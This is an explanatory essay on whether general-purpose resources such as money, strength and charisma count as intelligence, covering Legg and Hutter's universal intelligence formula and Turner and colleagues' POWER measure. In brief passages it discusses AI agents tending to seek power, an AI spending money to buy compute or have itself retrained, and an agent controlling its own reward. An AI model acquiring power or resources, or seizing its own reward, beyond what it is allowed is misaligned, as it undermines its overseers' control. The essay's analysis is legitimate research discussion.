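# Should money, connections and other general-purpose resources count as intelligence in AI systems?

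## Why does a common definition of intelligence seem to include money?

A widely quoted definition in artificial intelligence (AI) research comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who wrote in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) that "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ..." We will call this the goal-achievement definition.

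Suppose someone gives you a billion dollars. Whatever your aims, you can now hire experts, fund a laboratory, buy a newspaper or wait out a bad decade. Your ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments has grown enormously, yet nobody would say you became smarter. Physical strength, powerful friends, good looks and charm raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Either the definition is broader than the ordinary meaning of "intelligence", or it relies on an unstated assumption that excludes money. AI systems also differ in the money, computing power, tools and contacts that people give them, so a single score for a system's intelligence may combine its ability to work things out with the resources it was given.

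### Where the definition came from

Legg and Hutter gathered 71 definitions of intelligence: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They looked for common features and found that intelligence is a property an individual agent has as it interacts with its environment, that it is related to the agent's success at some goal, and that it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. The sentence above combines these features. Their longer paper from the same year, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), explains the reasoning. Talk of success or "profit" implies a goal, and psychologists' emphasis on learning and adapting implies that the agent does not know its surroundings in advance, which is why the definition includes the phrase "wide range".

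Many of the definitions Legg and Hutter collected restrict intelligence to mental causes of success, but none of the common features they extracted does. The American Psychological Association's definition refers to overcoming obstacles "by taking thought". The psychologist Cyril Burt wrote that in measuring a child's intelligence "we try to rule out" the effects of zeal, interest and industry, all of which plainly help a child to succeed. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, limited intelligence to "the computational part" of the ability to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter left out this kind of restriction because a machine might succeed through capacities that humans lack. They therefore treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, not as the possession of any particular set of them. But a definition based on effects also includes anything else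 that produces those effects, such as money.

AI researchers still had good reasons to want such a definition. An IQ score places a person relative to a population, which makes little sense for machines because some may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and their population changes with every advance in technology. Machines also differ from people and from one another in their bodies, senses and ways of communicating, and Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would fit dogs, flies, robots and chatbots as well as humans. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, gave further reasons in *What is Intelligence?* (2013). The definition ties intelligence to performance that can be measured from outside, so people can compare two systems without first settling whether they get their results through consciousness,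 brute-force calculation or something else. People also usually want to know about performance, such as whether an AI system works well enough to replace human workers or to improve its own abilities.

The definition is still in use. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) lists it first among five established definitions. Some newer proposals keep the range of environments and add conditions. For example, *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) describes a "resource-bounded capacity" to acquire and use internal structure that improves prediction and control. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) raises the most relevant objection here, that definitions based on adaptation or reward seem to concern only the final outcome and not the process of acquiring and using the ability.

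Legg and Hutter knew that raw success is a poor guide to intelligence. They remarked that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth if the measure were number of offspring. They also described a game in which a questioner offers a player twenty ten-dollar notes, one at a time, and asks "Yes or no?" The player wins each note by saying "yes". A sensible player has learned to say "yes" by the thirteenth note, but this time the questioner responds by shooting the player. A less intelligent player who never noticed the pattern might say "no" and live. Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence lies in taking the actions one would expect to lead to success, whether or not they do. Luck of this kind averages out over many environments, but the effect of a fortune does not if its owner carries it from one environment to the next.

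### The billion-dollar objection

Muehlhauser had already noticed the problem in 2011, in an online chapter called *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, which became part of his book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* (2013). After presenting the goal-achievement definition favorably, he imagined Bill Gates giving him ten billion dollars. The money would make him far better able to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, but he doubted that anyone would say his intelligence had increased. He proposed dividing what an agent achieves by the resources it uses, though this has its own difficulties.

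Michael Aird made the argument more fully in *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* (2020), where he lowered the sum to one billion and extended the argument beyond money. He argued that intelligence is only a subset of the things that increase an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments. He listed others that people do not normally count as intelligence, including wealth, physical strength, connections (such as friends in the halls of power), attractiveness and charisma. An amendment that mentions only money would therefore leave most of the problem unsolved. Two other definitions in Legg and Hutter's collection also seemed to him inadequate as they stand, "the ability to solve hard problems", from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and "Achieving complex goals in complex environments", from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

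The word "wide" in the definition does not seem to exclude money. Aird granted that a billion dollars would have been useless to somebody living before 1700 or so, and will probably be useless after the year 3000, whereas intelligence would help in both periods. Still, the money would help anyone, in any job and any country between 1900 and 2020, to achieve most of their goals, and that is a wide range by ordinary standards. People also usually count factual knowledge towards intelligence, even though knowing when each American president was born and died helps in far fewer situations than a billion dollars does.

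Aird conceded that charisma may be related to intelligence, and that money can in a sense buy intelligence, if a newly rich person pays for courses or retires to spend all day learning. He also conceded that intelligence helps people gain wealth and connections. He still thought it useful to distinguish intelligence from these other resources, and suggested drawing the line between choosing plans and merely carrying them out. He doubted that the oversight in the definition was very important. People already roughly agree on what "intelligence" means, so readers of the definition are unlikely to conclude that wealth is a form of intelligence. They probably won't notice that the wording includes wealth.

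One commenter on the essay defended Legg and Hutter, arguing that their mathematical version rates learning algorithms, while owning a billion dollars is a fact about the state of the world. Aird accepted that this defence might work under the modelling assumptions of *Universal Intelligence*, but pointed out that the *Collection* gives the one-sentence definition without those assumptions.

His relaxed view seems right for someone looking up a word, but less so for someone reasoning from the definition, because an implication can affect the argument even if nobody notices it. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel gives a recent example in *The mistake of conflating intelligence* (2026). He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, and the person he was talking to asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Patel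 admitted that he had basically defined intelligence as power.

### Agents, resources, capability and power

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions. Its *environment* is what it acts on and receives observations and rewards from. Legg and Hutter illustrate the pair with a game in which somebody tosses two 50-cent coins and a player guesses how many heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent and the guesses are its actions. The apparatus that tosses the coins and pays out is the environment, the fallen coins are the observation, and the dollar (or its absence) is the reward. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads come up a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player works this out after some rounds and changes its guess. A billion dollars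 would not help the player, because the game offers no way to spend it, but money can be spent in most of the environments that people care about.

A *resource* is something, such as money or computing time, that is useful for many goals but gets used up or tied up when an agent applies it to one of them. Only part of Aird's list fits this description. Wealth is a resource, and connections come close, since favours run out. Strength, looks and charisma don't run out that way, and they stay with the person. A reason for not counting money as intelligence may therefore not apply to these traits.

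*Capability* means what a system can do under stated conditions, including the tools, money and time it has. Chess shows why the conditions need to be stated. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online supplement to a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, observes that the former world champion Magnus Carlsen could start a game without one of his rooks and would probably still beat you. Skill and pieces both contribute to winning, so to judge Carlsen's skill from a win, you have to know how many pieces he gave up.

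*Power* is how far an actor can bring about what it wants from its present position, whatever the source of that ability. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes it as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney names money, energy and computing power as all-purpose resources that may raise an agent's chances of success whatever its goals, though he says this generality is quite idealised. He also notes that one natural reading of "power" is the ability to bring about the things you happen to desire. To predict the behaviour of an agent whose goals are unknown, he prefers a notion that does not depend on those desires.

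*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as "the ability to achieve a wide range of goals", and its first example is that money is power. This looks like Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence under another name. The difference is that the paper attributes power to a position, meaning a state of the world, and assumes that whoever occupies it acts as well as possible. A position's power is then the best result attainable from it, averaged over many possible goals.

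In a toy case from the paper, each place where an agent might end up has a random value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent at a dead end can reach only one place, whose value averages 1/2. An agent that could end up in either of two places can pick the better one, whose value averages 2/3. The second agent is no cleverer than the first. It does better on average because it has more options, which is also what money provides.

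Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as a property of the agent and measure it across different environments. Two agents in the same position can differ in intelligence, and an agent's power can change greatly with its position. In the billion-dollar case, only the agent's position changes. Whether that raises "an agent's ability" depends on whether the position counts as part of the agent, which the informal definition doesn't specify.

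### Three questions in one dispute

People who argue about the billion dollars may be asking what "intelligence" means, what a test should measure, or what a forecast of AI power should track, and these questions can have different answers.

No one in the dispute thinks that "intelligence" ordinarily covers a bank balance, so the question of English usage is nearly settled. To avoid arguing over the word, Muehlhauser recommended replacing it with the intended meaning, such as "problem-solving ability". The method resembles the party game Taboo, where players must describe a thing without using the obvious words for it. For example, two people might disagree over whether a tree that falls unheard makes a sound because one means vibrations in the air and the other means an experience in somebody's head. Once each states the meaning and drops the word, they have nothing left to dispute. Replacing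 "intelligence" in this way resolves the disagreement over the word, but it does not decide which of the things people mean by it a researcher should measure.

The question of money also arises in testing, because every test gives the system some resources, even if only a time limit. When two AI systems take the same test with different budgets, the gap between their scores reflects both the systems and the budgets. A company choosing between two services as sold may want that comparison, but a researcher who wants to know which system reasons better has to equalise the budgets or at least report them. This is an issue of what psychologists call construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its makers intend. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They note that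 OpenAI's model GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent of people taking the bar exam, and that this reveals remarkably little about its ability to practise law, because the exam emphasises memorised subject knowledge and gives too little weight to skills that are harder to examine.

Forecasts need to account for money however intelligence is defined, because a system with a bank account, a laboratory and a staff can do things that an identical system without them cannot. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that the property that matters in judging AI's impact is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. They point out that modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors and owe their far greater power to knowledge, tools and technology. Someone can accept all of this and still expect AI systems to gain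 power mainly through intelligence, since knowledge and tools are themselves largely products of thinking. How readily intelligence leads to power is an empirical question that cannot be settled by definition.

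## Does the mathematical version of that definition count money?

Legg and Hutter turned their sentence into a formula called universal intelligence. The sentence leaves open whether money counts as intelligence, but the formula excludes it. A bank balance is part of the environment, so two agents that choose in the same way get the same score whatever they own. However, skill in earning and spending money does affect the score, and so does any extra thinking that money has paid for.

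### The formula

The agent and the environment take turns sending each other symbols. The environment sends a perception, made up of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent replies with an action from a fixed list, such as left, right, up and down. The history is the record of everything sent so far. An agent (π) is a rule that takes the history and gives a probability for each possible next action, and an environment (μ) is a rule that does the same for the next perception. Legg and Hutter don't specify how the agent works inside, so π could even be a human pushing buttons on a keyboard.

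The universal intelligence of an agent, for which they use the Greek capital upsilon, is

**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)**

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set called E.

V(π, μ) is the total reward an agent can expect in environment μ. Adding up rewards over an endless future is awkward because the ranking of two agents can depend on how many cycles are counted. In the paper's example, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, while the other explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 cycles the explorer leads by 936 to 900. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards by a constant factor per cycle, but this limits how far ahead an agent benefits from planning. With a factor of 0.95, the limit is about 20 cycles. Legg and Hutter wanted a single measure without an adjustable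 setting, so they admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. V therefore always lies between 0 and 1.

E contains every environment that stays within this limit and whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. It represents "a wide range of environments" in the formula, and the range is about as wide as possible. It includes games, economies and physical worlds, along with a great many environments unlike anything in the real world.

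K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the *reference machine*. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long irregular string usually has no short program. The weight 2^(−K) halves with every extra bit, so an environment whose shortest program is 2 bits long gets a weight of 1/4, and one whose shortest program is 10 bits long gets about 1/1000.

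There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. People asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a polynomial also fits all four numbers and continues with 58. Under the weighting, agents that favor simple explanations do better on average.

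Comparing some simple agents shows what raises the score. An agent that acts at random does badly almost everywhere. One that keeps a table of which actions earned rewards after which observations does better. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, ranks below the table-keeper because it is superb at chess but useless in nearly every other environment. Remembering more of the past helps, and so does planning. In one environment, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward each turn, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a large one. An agent that considers only the next reward will usually stay at the bottom, even though climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much over two turns. All these improvements change how the agent chooses. A gift of money cannot be an improvement of this kind, because π does not include anything the agent owns. The agent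 can send the symbol for "pay", but the environment determines whether the payment goes through.

### A rich start and a poor start

The commenter who defended Legg and Hutter against Aird relied on this feature, arguing that wealth depends on the state of the world and that the only thing an agent brings to every environment is its ability to reason. On this view, Aird had conflated the ability to achieve goals in general within a single fixed environment, which depends heavily on resources, with the ability to earn high reward across many environments, which is what the formula measures.

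To see how the reply works, suppose that E contained only two environments, which are the same economy except that the agent begins with nothing in "start poor" and with a fortune in "start rich". Let the shortest program for "start poor" be 2 bits long and the one for "start rich" 3 bits, since it also has to specify the fortune. (Real environments would need much longer programs.) A clever agent and a dull agent each act in both environments.

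| | Start poor (weight 1/4) | Start rich (weight 1/8) | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clever agent | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2375 |
| Dull agent | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.15 |

The clever agent's total is 1/4 × 0.5 + 1/8 × 0.9 = 0.2375, and the dull agent's is 1/4 × 0.2 + 1/8 × 0.8 = 0.15, so the clever agent is more intelligent by this measure. But a dull agent that starts rich collects 0.8, while a clever agent that starts poor collects only 0.5, so anyone watching that pair would see the dull agent get its way more often. That comparison doesn't affect the result, because each agent's total includes both starts.

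The fortune also makes the two agents harder to tell apart. Cleverness adds 0.3 for an agent that starts poor but only 0.1 for one that starts rich. Legg and Hutter describe an extreme case, a very complex environment that gives every agent the maximum reward, even one that does nothing. Such an environment adds the same amount to every agent's total, so it cannot affect the ranking. A fortune big enough to guarantee success would have the same effect.

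Knowledge that gives access to money is a harder case, because the formula does give it a very small amount of credit. If an agent has the password to a billion-dollar account built into it, the password is part of π, since it amounts to a tendency to send certain symbols. But it helps only in environments that contain the account and accept that password. If the password is random and 40 bits long, specifying it adds roughly 40 bits to the program for each such environment, which cuts the environment's weight by a factor of about a trillion. Knowing the birth dates of American presidents, Aird's example of factual knowledge, likewise adds almost nothing to a sum over all computable environments. In this respect the formula is narrower than the everyday meaning of "intelligence".

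A general skill with money counts for more. If an agent can work out that saving now buys more later in any world with something like prices, it will collect extra reward in all of those worlds. How much this matters depends on the weights. Add a third agent to the example, a steward that scores 0.4 from the poor start and 1.0 from the rich one. Its total is 0.225, just behind the clever agent's 0.2375. If the rich start has the shorter program on a different reference machine, so that the two weights swap, the steward moves ahead with 0.3 to the clever agent's 0.2875.

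Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can alter agents' relative intelligence. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine is simple, and they report that the ranking of their simple agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of reference machine. They also say that nobody had yet found an elegant way to single out one machine. So the formula excludes money itself from the score, but the choice of reference machine still affects how much an agent's handling of money counts.

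Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest approximating it by generating environment programs at random, running the agent in each one and weighting its results by program length. The tester could also go through the programs in order, starting with the shortest, but would then have to reset the agent between environments so that it couldn't cheat by learning the order. Each environment also starts afresh, so the agent can't carry money from one to the next. Outside a test, a company or an AI system that works for a year keeps its earnings from one task to the next, so its later results reflect its savings as well as its skill.

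### A measure attached to positions

Money does count in the measure that Turner and colleagues attach to a state of the world, s, and write in capitals as POWER. A goal is a reward function R, which assigns a reward to every state. V\*(s) is the most reward that any agent could expect to collect from s onwards, where each further step into the future multiplies the reward by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. Then

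**POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]**

where the average covers many possible goals, drawn from a distribution that the user of the formula chooses. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in the starting state, since the agent had no control over that. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1, and brings the result back to the scale of a single step's reward.

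In a dead end, where the agent stays forever, V\*(s) equals R(s)/(1 − γ), and the whole expression reduces to the average of R(s). For rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula therefore gives the same values as the earlier toy case, 1/2 for a dead end and 2/3 for a lasting choice between two places. Turner and colleagues also work out an intermediate case, in which the agent can stay where it is or go back and forth to a second state, but cannot stay in the second state. With γ close to 1, this position has a POWER of about 0.58, because an option the agent can use only every other turn adds some POWER, but less than one it can keep.

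To see how money raises POWER, imagine a traveller at a railway station where nine trains leave for nine different towns. He will stay for good in whichever town he reaches, and each town's value to him is a random number between 0 and 1. The best of *n* such towns is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, so his position has a POWER of 2/3 if he can afford tickets to only two of the towns and 9/10 if he can afford any ticket. His skill makes no difference, because the formula assumes he makes the best possible choice. With more money he can still reach every town he could reach with less, so he is at least as well placed whatever he wants.

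Real positions are rarely so easy to compare, since a rich person may have different options from a poor person as well as more of them. Turner and colleagues therefore prove a more general result. Suppose the options at one state include a copy of the options at another, though the copied options may lead to different places. Then the state with more options has at least as much POWER for most distributions of goals. "Most" means that, for any distribution, if we count all the ways of reshuffling which states receive which rewards, at least as many favour the state with more options as favour the other state.

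Some distributions over goals favour the state with fewer options. If the only goal is to be in the dead end, the dead end has the highest possible POWER. So the choice of goals matters, much as the choice of reference machine matters for universal intelligence. A billion dollars gives a position high POWER when the average includes many goals that money can advance, as most lists of human goals would.

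In the table above, universal intelligence combines the numbers along a row. Calculating POWER is more like picking the best number in a column, although the full calculation would repeat this for many goals.

Neither measure gives the 0.8 that the dull agent collects from its rich start. That figure depends on both the agent and its position, and it is what matters to anyone who has to deal with the agent. The question about Donald Trump that troubled Patel involves judging people in very different positions only by what they achieve from there, which means comparing figures of this kind.

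### Where does the agent end?

Aird agreed that spelling out the formula's assumptions might answer his complaint about the one-sentence definition. One could add, for instance, that everything except the agent's way of choosing counts as part of the environment.

His other objection is harder to answer. People naturally speak of strength and charisma as properties of a person, and both help in many environments. Aird did not find it obvious that they belong to the environment any more than intelligence does. In humans, he argued, all of these capabilities arise from the physical body, unless one believes in a separate mind.

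The commenter answered that one learning algorithm may be more charismatic than another, if it has social skills built in or learns them easily. But it makes no sense to call an algorithm physically stronger, so strength must belong to the environment. On this view, knowing what to say to a nervous investor would count towards intelligence, while a pleasant voice and a strong back would be part of the environment. Legg and Hutter point out that much of the human brain specialises in handling information from the human senses, and they wonder whether humans might have a rather modest universal intelligence compared with some machine learning algorithms.

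The division seems more natural for AI systems, because people can run the same program on different computers and connect it to different robots or bank accounts. But a program's memory and the numbers it learned in training are also physical states of hardware, which somebody can alter or switch off. If everything that depends on the state of the world fell outside the agent, its memory and learning would fall outside too, and there would be nothing left to score. The commenter's criterion therefore cannot exclude the bank balance without a prior decision to draw the boundary around whatever does the choosing. The commenter conceded that the boundary "gets fuzzier in an embedded context", where the agent is part of the world it acts on.

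Legg and Hutter faced a similar difficulty over reward. They note that reward for particular agents is not built into the universe. It is an interpretation of the state of the world, and in humans this interpretation happens internally, as with the pain of touching something hot, so perhaps reward should be part of the agent. But an agent with complete control over its own rewards could give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to a person taking drugs, and the framework would become meaningless. They grant that a more accurate framework would separate the agent, the environment and the goal system. They put the goal system in the environment because this was sufficient for their purposes, so here, at least, they chose the boundary for convenience.

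Money makes the choice of boundary between agent and environment matter, because it can buy improvements to the agent. In the formula, π is a fixed rule. The environment can send it information but cannot repair it, damage it or make it cleverer. A real AI system with a billion dollars could pay for faster processors or have engineers retrain it. The formula allows two descriptions of such a purchase. In one, the new equipment is part of the environment and the original agent uses it, so the agent's intelligence has not changed. In the other, the new equipment is part of the agent, and this larger agent has a higher Υ. The events and results are the same in both, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either description.

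Turner and colleagues' framework has the same limitation. It represents an agent's shutdown as a terminal state, a state of the environment that the agent can't leave. But the reasoning that finds the best action takes place outside the environment, so nothing that happens in the environment can make it better or worse.

A boundary drawn by convention can still be useful if everyone draws it in the same place. To compare two trained AI models, researchers could agree to count each model's learned numbers and working memory as the agent, and its bank account as the environment. Computing power is harder to place. The formula doesn't penalize anything that happens between a perception and the next action. Because agent and environment take turns, an agent that needs a century for each move scores the same as one that makes identical moves in a second. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter,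 gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment that might fit its experience and every possible future, which no real computer could do.

Legg and Hutter accept this consequence. They say they do not care whether an agent succeeds through a very clever algorithm or an impossibly large look-up table of prepared answers. They consider efficiency an important aim of research but leave it out of their definition of intelligence.

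Whether the billion dollars raises an agent's Υ therefore depends on when it is spent. Money in the agent's bank account adds nothing, but if somebody spends it beforehand on processors and counts them as part of the agent, Υ may rise considerably. The extra computing power lets a planning program look further ahead, and in the playground slide example, looking just one step further changed the agent's choice and raised its reward.

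## What could separate intelligence from wealth, strength, connections, looks and charisma?

Legg and Hutter's formula excludes money from an agent's score only after somebody has decided what belongs to the agent. There are at least four ways to decide this. Intelligence might be the part of an agent's ability that consists of computing, or the part that helps it choose plans as well as carry them out. It might be whatever the agent takes with it into any setting, or whatever nobody can hand over instantly. All four exclude a billion dollars, but they differ on whether they exclude charisma and strength, and the last one works much worse for machines than for people.

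### Intelligence as computation

John McCarthy's definition of intelligence differs from Legg and Hutter's mainly in being restricted to computation. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), a set of questions and answers for laypeople, McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." Money, strength and good looks can help someone achieve goals, but the definition excludes them because they don't compute.

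Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward), adopted the definition almost word for word. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview with the psychologist Stephen Hanson, he said intelligence was simpler than Hanson's account suggested. He also called cats really intelligent and pointed out that abilities come in degrees, so there is no sharp line between having intelligence and lacking it.

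The definition still needs an account of what it means to have a goal. In *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, Sutton (2020) noted that a resident can usefully think of a thermostat as trying to keep the rooms warm, while someone repairing it has to think about how the mechanism works. He concluded that a goal-achieving system is one that people understand better through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Andy Matuschak, in notes on an earlier version of Sutton's argument, wrote that having a goal lies in the relation between the observer and the object, not in the object alone.

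The thermostat also illustrates the word "computational". If the owner installs a furnace twice as powerful, the house warms up faster, so the heating system gets better at reaching its goal. But the part that senses the temperature and determines when to turn the furnace on hasn't changed. If the owner instead buys a thermostat that learns when the family gets up and starts heating half an hour earlier, the computational part has improved. Like the bigger furnace, a gift of money helps someone reach their goals without improving the computational part.

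However, plenty of computing is not intelligent, and McCarthy admitted that nobody could yet say in general which computational procedures are. His example was repeating back a long string of digits, which goes along with other intellectual abilities in children but is trivial for even a very limited computer. So we can use McCarthy's definition to exclude a bank balance from intelligence, but not to measure how much intelligence a particular program has.

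It is also unclear where in the body computation stops. *Intelligence as Computation* (2024) argues that the body contributes something distinct to intelligence, but that separating the brain from the body is the wrong way to explain this, since the brain is part of the body. Some legged machines can walk down a gentle slope without a motor or computer, because the natural swing of their legs produces movements that a controller would otherwise have to calculate. If that swing counts as computation, part of a body's design counts towards intelligence, though strength alone still doesn't, because a stronger muscle only adds force.

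### Choosing plans and carrying them out

Aird looked for a dividing line in the definitions that Legg and Hutter had collected, especially those by psychologists. Some refer to "mental" or "intellectual" abilities, terms that themselves need defining. Others give examples, such as learning, reasoning and remembering, which Aird found useful but not fully satisfactory. He suggested that intelligence helps an agent both select or develop plans that fit its values and carry them out, while wealth and charisma mainly help with carrying them out.

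Aird thought the distinction mattered because some well-intentioned agents have counterproductive plans. Suppose a charity ships free clothes to a poor country and unknowingly puts local tailors out of business. A donor who doubles the charity's budget would increase the damage, while an employee who works out what happened to the tailors may get the charity to change its plan. In Aird's metaphor, more money may only help such agents drive faster down a harmful path, while more intelligence can also help them correct their course.

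Aird and Justin Shovelain developed this into a framework for people who want to improve the long-term future. It rates an actor, which may be a person, a company or a whole government, on three qualities:

- *Benevolence* is how well the actor's values fit the goal of making the long-term future better.
- *Intelligence* covers the intellectual abilities and factual beliefs that help the actor make and carry out plans that suit its values.
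- *Power* covers non-intellectual abilities and resources that help it carry out its plans, such as wealth, political influence, persuasiveness and physical force.

Aird and Shovelain illustrated a difference in intelligence rather than benevolence with two people who care equally about future generations. One works to prevent human extinction, while the other campaigns against nuclear power. Aird and Shovelain said they were not really arguing against such campaigns.

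The framework ranks benevolence, intelligence and power by how safe it is to increase them. Making an actor more benevolent will very rarely do harm. Making it more intelligent is often good, but not if its values are bad enough, since a terrorist who understands biotechnology is more dangerous than one who doesn't. Giving it more power is riskier still, because the actor needs sensible plans as well as decent values. A change in one quality also tends to matter more when the other two are high. Aird and Shovelain acknowledged that intelligence also helps an actor carry out plans, so one could merge it with power as "capability". They kept the two apart because differences in intelligence are more likely to change which plan an actor chooses.

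Money can also change which plan an actor chooses. Aird and Shovelain noted that a grant-making foundation can hire research analysts and so find better causes to support. Money can change the plan even when it isn't spent on advice. Someone with savings may sensibly start a business, while the same person without savings would sensibly take a steady job. The person chooses equally well in both cases, but from different options. Aird's distinction therefore works better if it concerns how well an actor chooses among the available options, rather than which plan the actor picks.

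One commenter on the framework pointed out that some sources of power favour good answers over bad ones. Norms of rigorous, reproducible science give prestige to researchers who get real results and make it harder for them to use that prestige to promote bad work. Debate and betting can similarly give correct views an advantage. These practices are not any individual's mental ability. But if the actor is a government or a research field, they help it choose better plans, so there is a case for counting them as part of its intelligence under Aird's distinction.

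### What an agent takes along and what it can give away

Aird's commenter relied on the idea that intelligence is whatever comes along with the agent, which works poorly for people. Someone who moves to another country keeps their strength and looks as reliably as their intelligence, and can have a bank transfer their money. A lawyer's skill may not carry over, because the new country has different laws and perhaps another language.

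To exclude money, "any setting" has to include places where nobody accepts it, such as the earlier coin-guessing game. But that would also exclude nearly all factual knowledge and any skill that depends on a particular language, because they are useless in some settings too. This leaves something like a general capacity to learn, which is much narrower than what people usually mean by intelligence. AI systems add a further problem, because a company could connect a model to the same bank account everywhere it works, and the account would then go with it into every setting.

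Whether somebody can hand a thing over at once separates intelligence from wealth, but not from strength or looks. A rich chess champion can give a friend a billion dollars by signing a document, but she can't sign over her skill at chess, her muscles or her face. Some kinds of power are also hard to give away. *intelligence as privilege escalation* describes power as "a partially non-transferable asset", and when a politician retires in favour of a protégé, the voters may not follow.

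AI makes skill easy to hand over. Most of what a model learns in training is stored in its *weights*, a very long list of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the same model, so a skill that took months to train can reach a new owner in the time it takes to transfer a file. In *Robot-Use Agents*, the computer scientist Phillip Isola (2026) described how a language model in a data centre could control robots over the internet, without any new sensors, motors or chips in the robots. A device that is not intelligent today could become intelligent tomorrow through a software update. If being easy to hand over made something a mere resource, the model's skill would count as one.

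A person who gives away a billion dollars no longer has it, but the owner of an AI model can copy the weights and keep the original. Running the copies does take computers, which can't do anything else in the meantime. Teachers also keep the facts they teach. Asking whether the giver loses the thing therefore separates money from a model's skill better than asking whether anyone can hand it over. This test doesn't identify intelligence by itself, because an owner can also share the design of a strong robot arm without losing it, and that design isn't intelligence.

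### The five assets compared

The table applies these four lines to the assets on Aird's list. "Yes" means that the asset would count as intelligence by that line.

| Asset | Does it consist of computing? | Does it help choose plans? | Does it work in any setting? | Is it impossible to hand over at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | No | Only indirectly, by buying advice or time to think | No, it needs someone who accepts money | No |
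| Strength | No, but controlling the body does | No | No, though it goes wherever the body goes | Yes for people; no for software that can switch to a stronger robot |
| Connections | No, but making and keeping them does | Partly, because friends pass on information | No, they depend on a particular society | Partly, because an introduction doesn't pass on trust |
| Looks | No | No | No, they depend on who is looking | Yes for people; no for an on-screen character |
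| Charisma | Partly | Partly, because understanding people also improves plans | No, it needs an audience | Yes for people; no for AI models that someone can copy |

McCarthy's distinction and Aird's come closest to ordinary usage, and they agree on most of the list. Neither of the other two distinctions gives acceptable answers on its own. The choice between McCarthy's and Aird's depends on the purpose. McCarthy's suits a researcher comparing two AI models, who wants to separate what each model works out from what its owner has given it. Aird's is more useful to someone deciding whether to fund an organisation or train its staff.

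### Facts, and getting people to work together

Aird's example of the American presidents' dates shows that being useful for many purposes cannot be what makes something intelligence. His own line better explains why facts count. Knowing that a bridge is closed improves a driver's choice of route, while a full tank of petrol doesn't. Knowing the presidents' dates hardly ever improves anyone's choices, but it is the same kind of thing as knowing that the bridge is closed.

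Psychologists have long treated knowledge as a separate component of intelligence. Raymond Cattell distinguished *fluid* intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, from *crystallised* intelligence, which includes a person's accumulated knowledge and skills. Others exclude particular knowledge from intelligence. In the introduction to *Rationality and Intelligence* (1985), the psychologist Jonathan Baron asked readers to imagine that they could specify the intellectual traits they wanted in a president, but not what the president would know or believe. The separation is harder to make for AI models because training stores facts and ways of reasoning in the same weights.

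Social abilities are harder to classify in Aird and Shovelain's framework. They listed the ability to coordinate with others under intelligence and persuasive ability under power, but both can draw on the same understanding of people. That understanding helps a strike organiser find out what each group of workers wants, work out demands that all of them could accept, and persuade the doubtful ones.

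Separating coordination from persuasion makes some sense if coordination includes learning from other people, since what the organiser hears may change the plan, whereas persuasion wins support for a plan that already exists. That fits Aird's distinction between choosing plans and carrying them out. It doesn't fit the framework's description of power as *non-intellectual* abilities and resources, because finding an argument that will convince a particular person is intellectual work. The framework distinguishes both mental from non-mental assets and choosing plans from carrying them out, and these distinctions classify persuasion differently because it is a mental ability used to carry out plans.

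### Is charisma mental?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that charisma is part of intelligence because the brain produces it. He complained that people who say professional success takes more than intelligence talk as though charisma came from some other organ. He thought they associated the word "intelligence" with book-learning and pictured a chess grandmaster who can't get a date or a professor who couldn't survive outside a university. He instead pictured a human being, as opposed to other animals.

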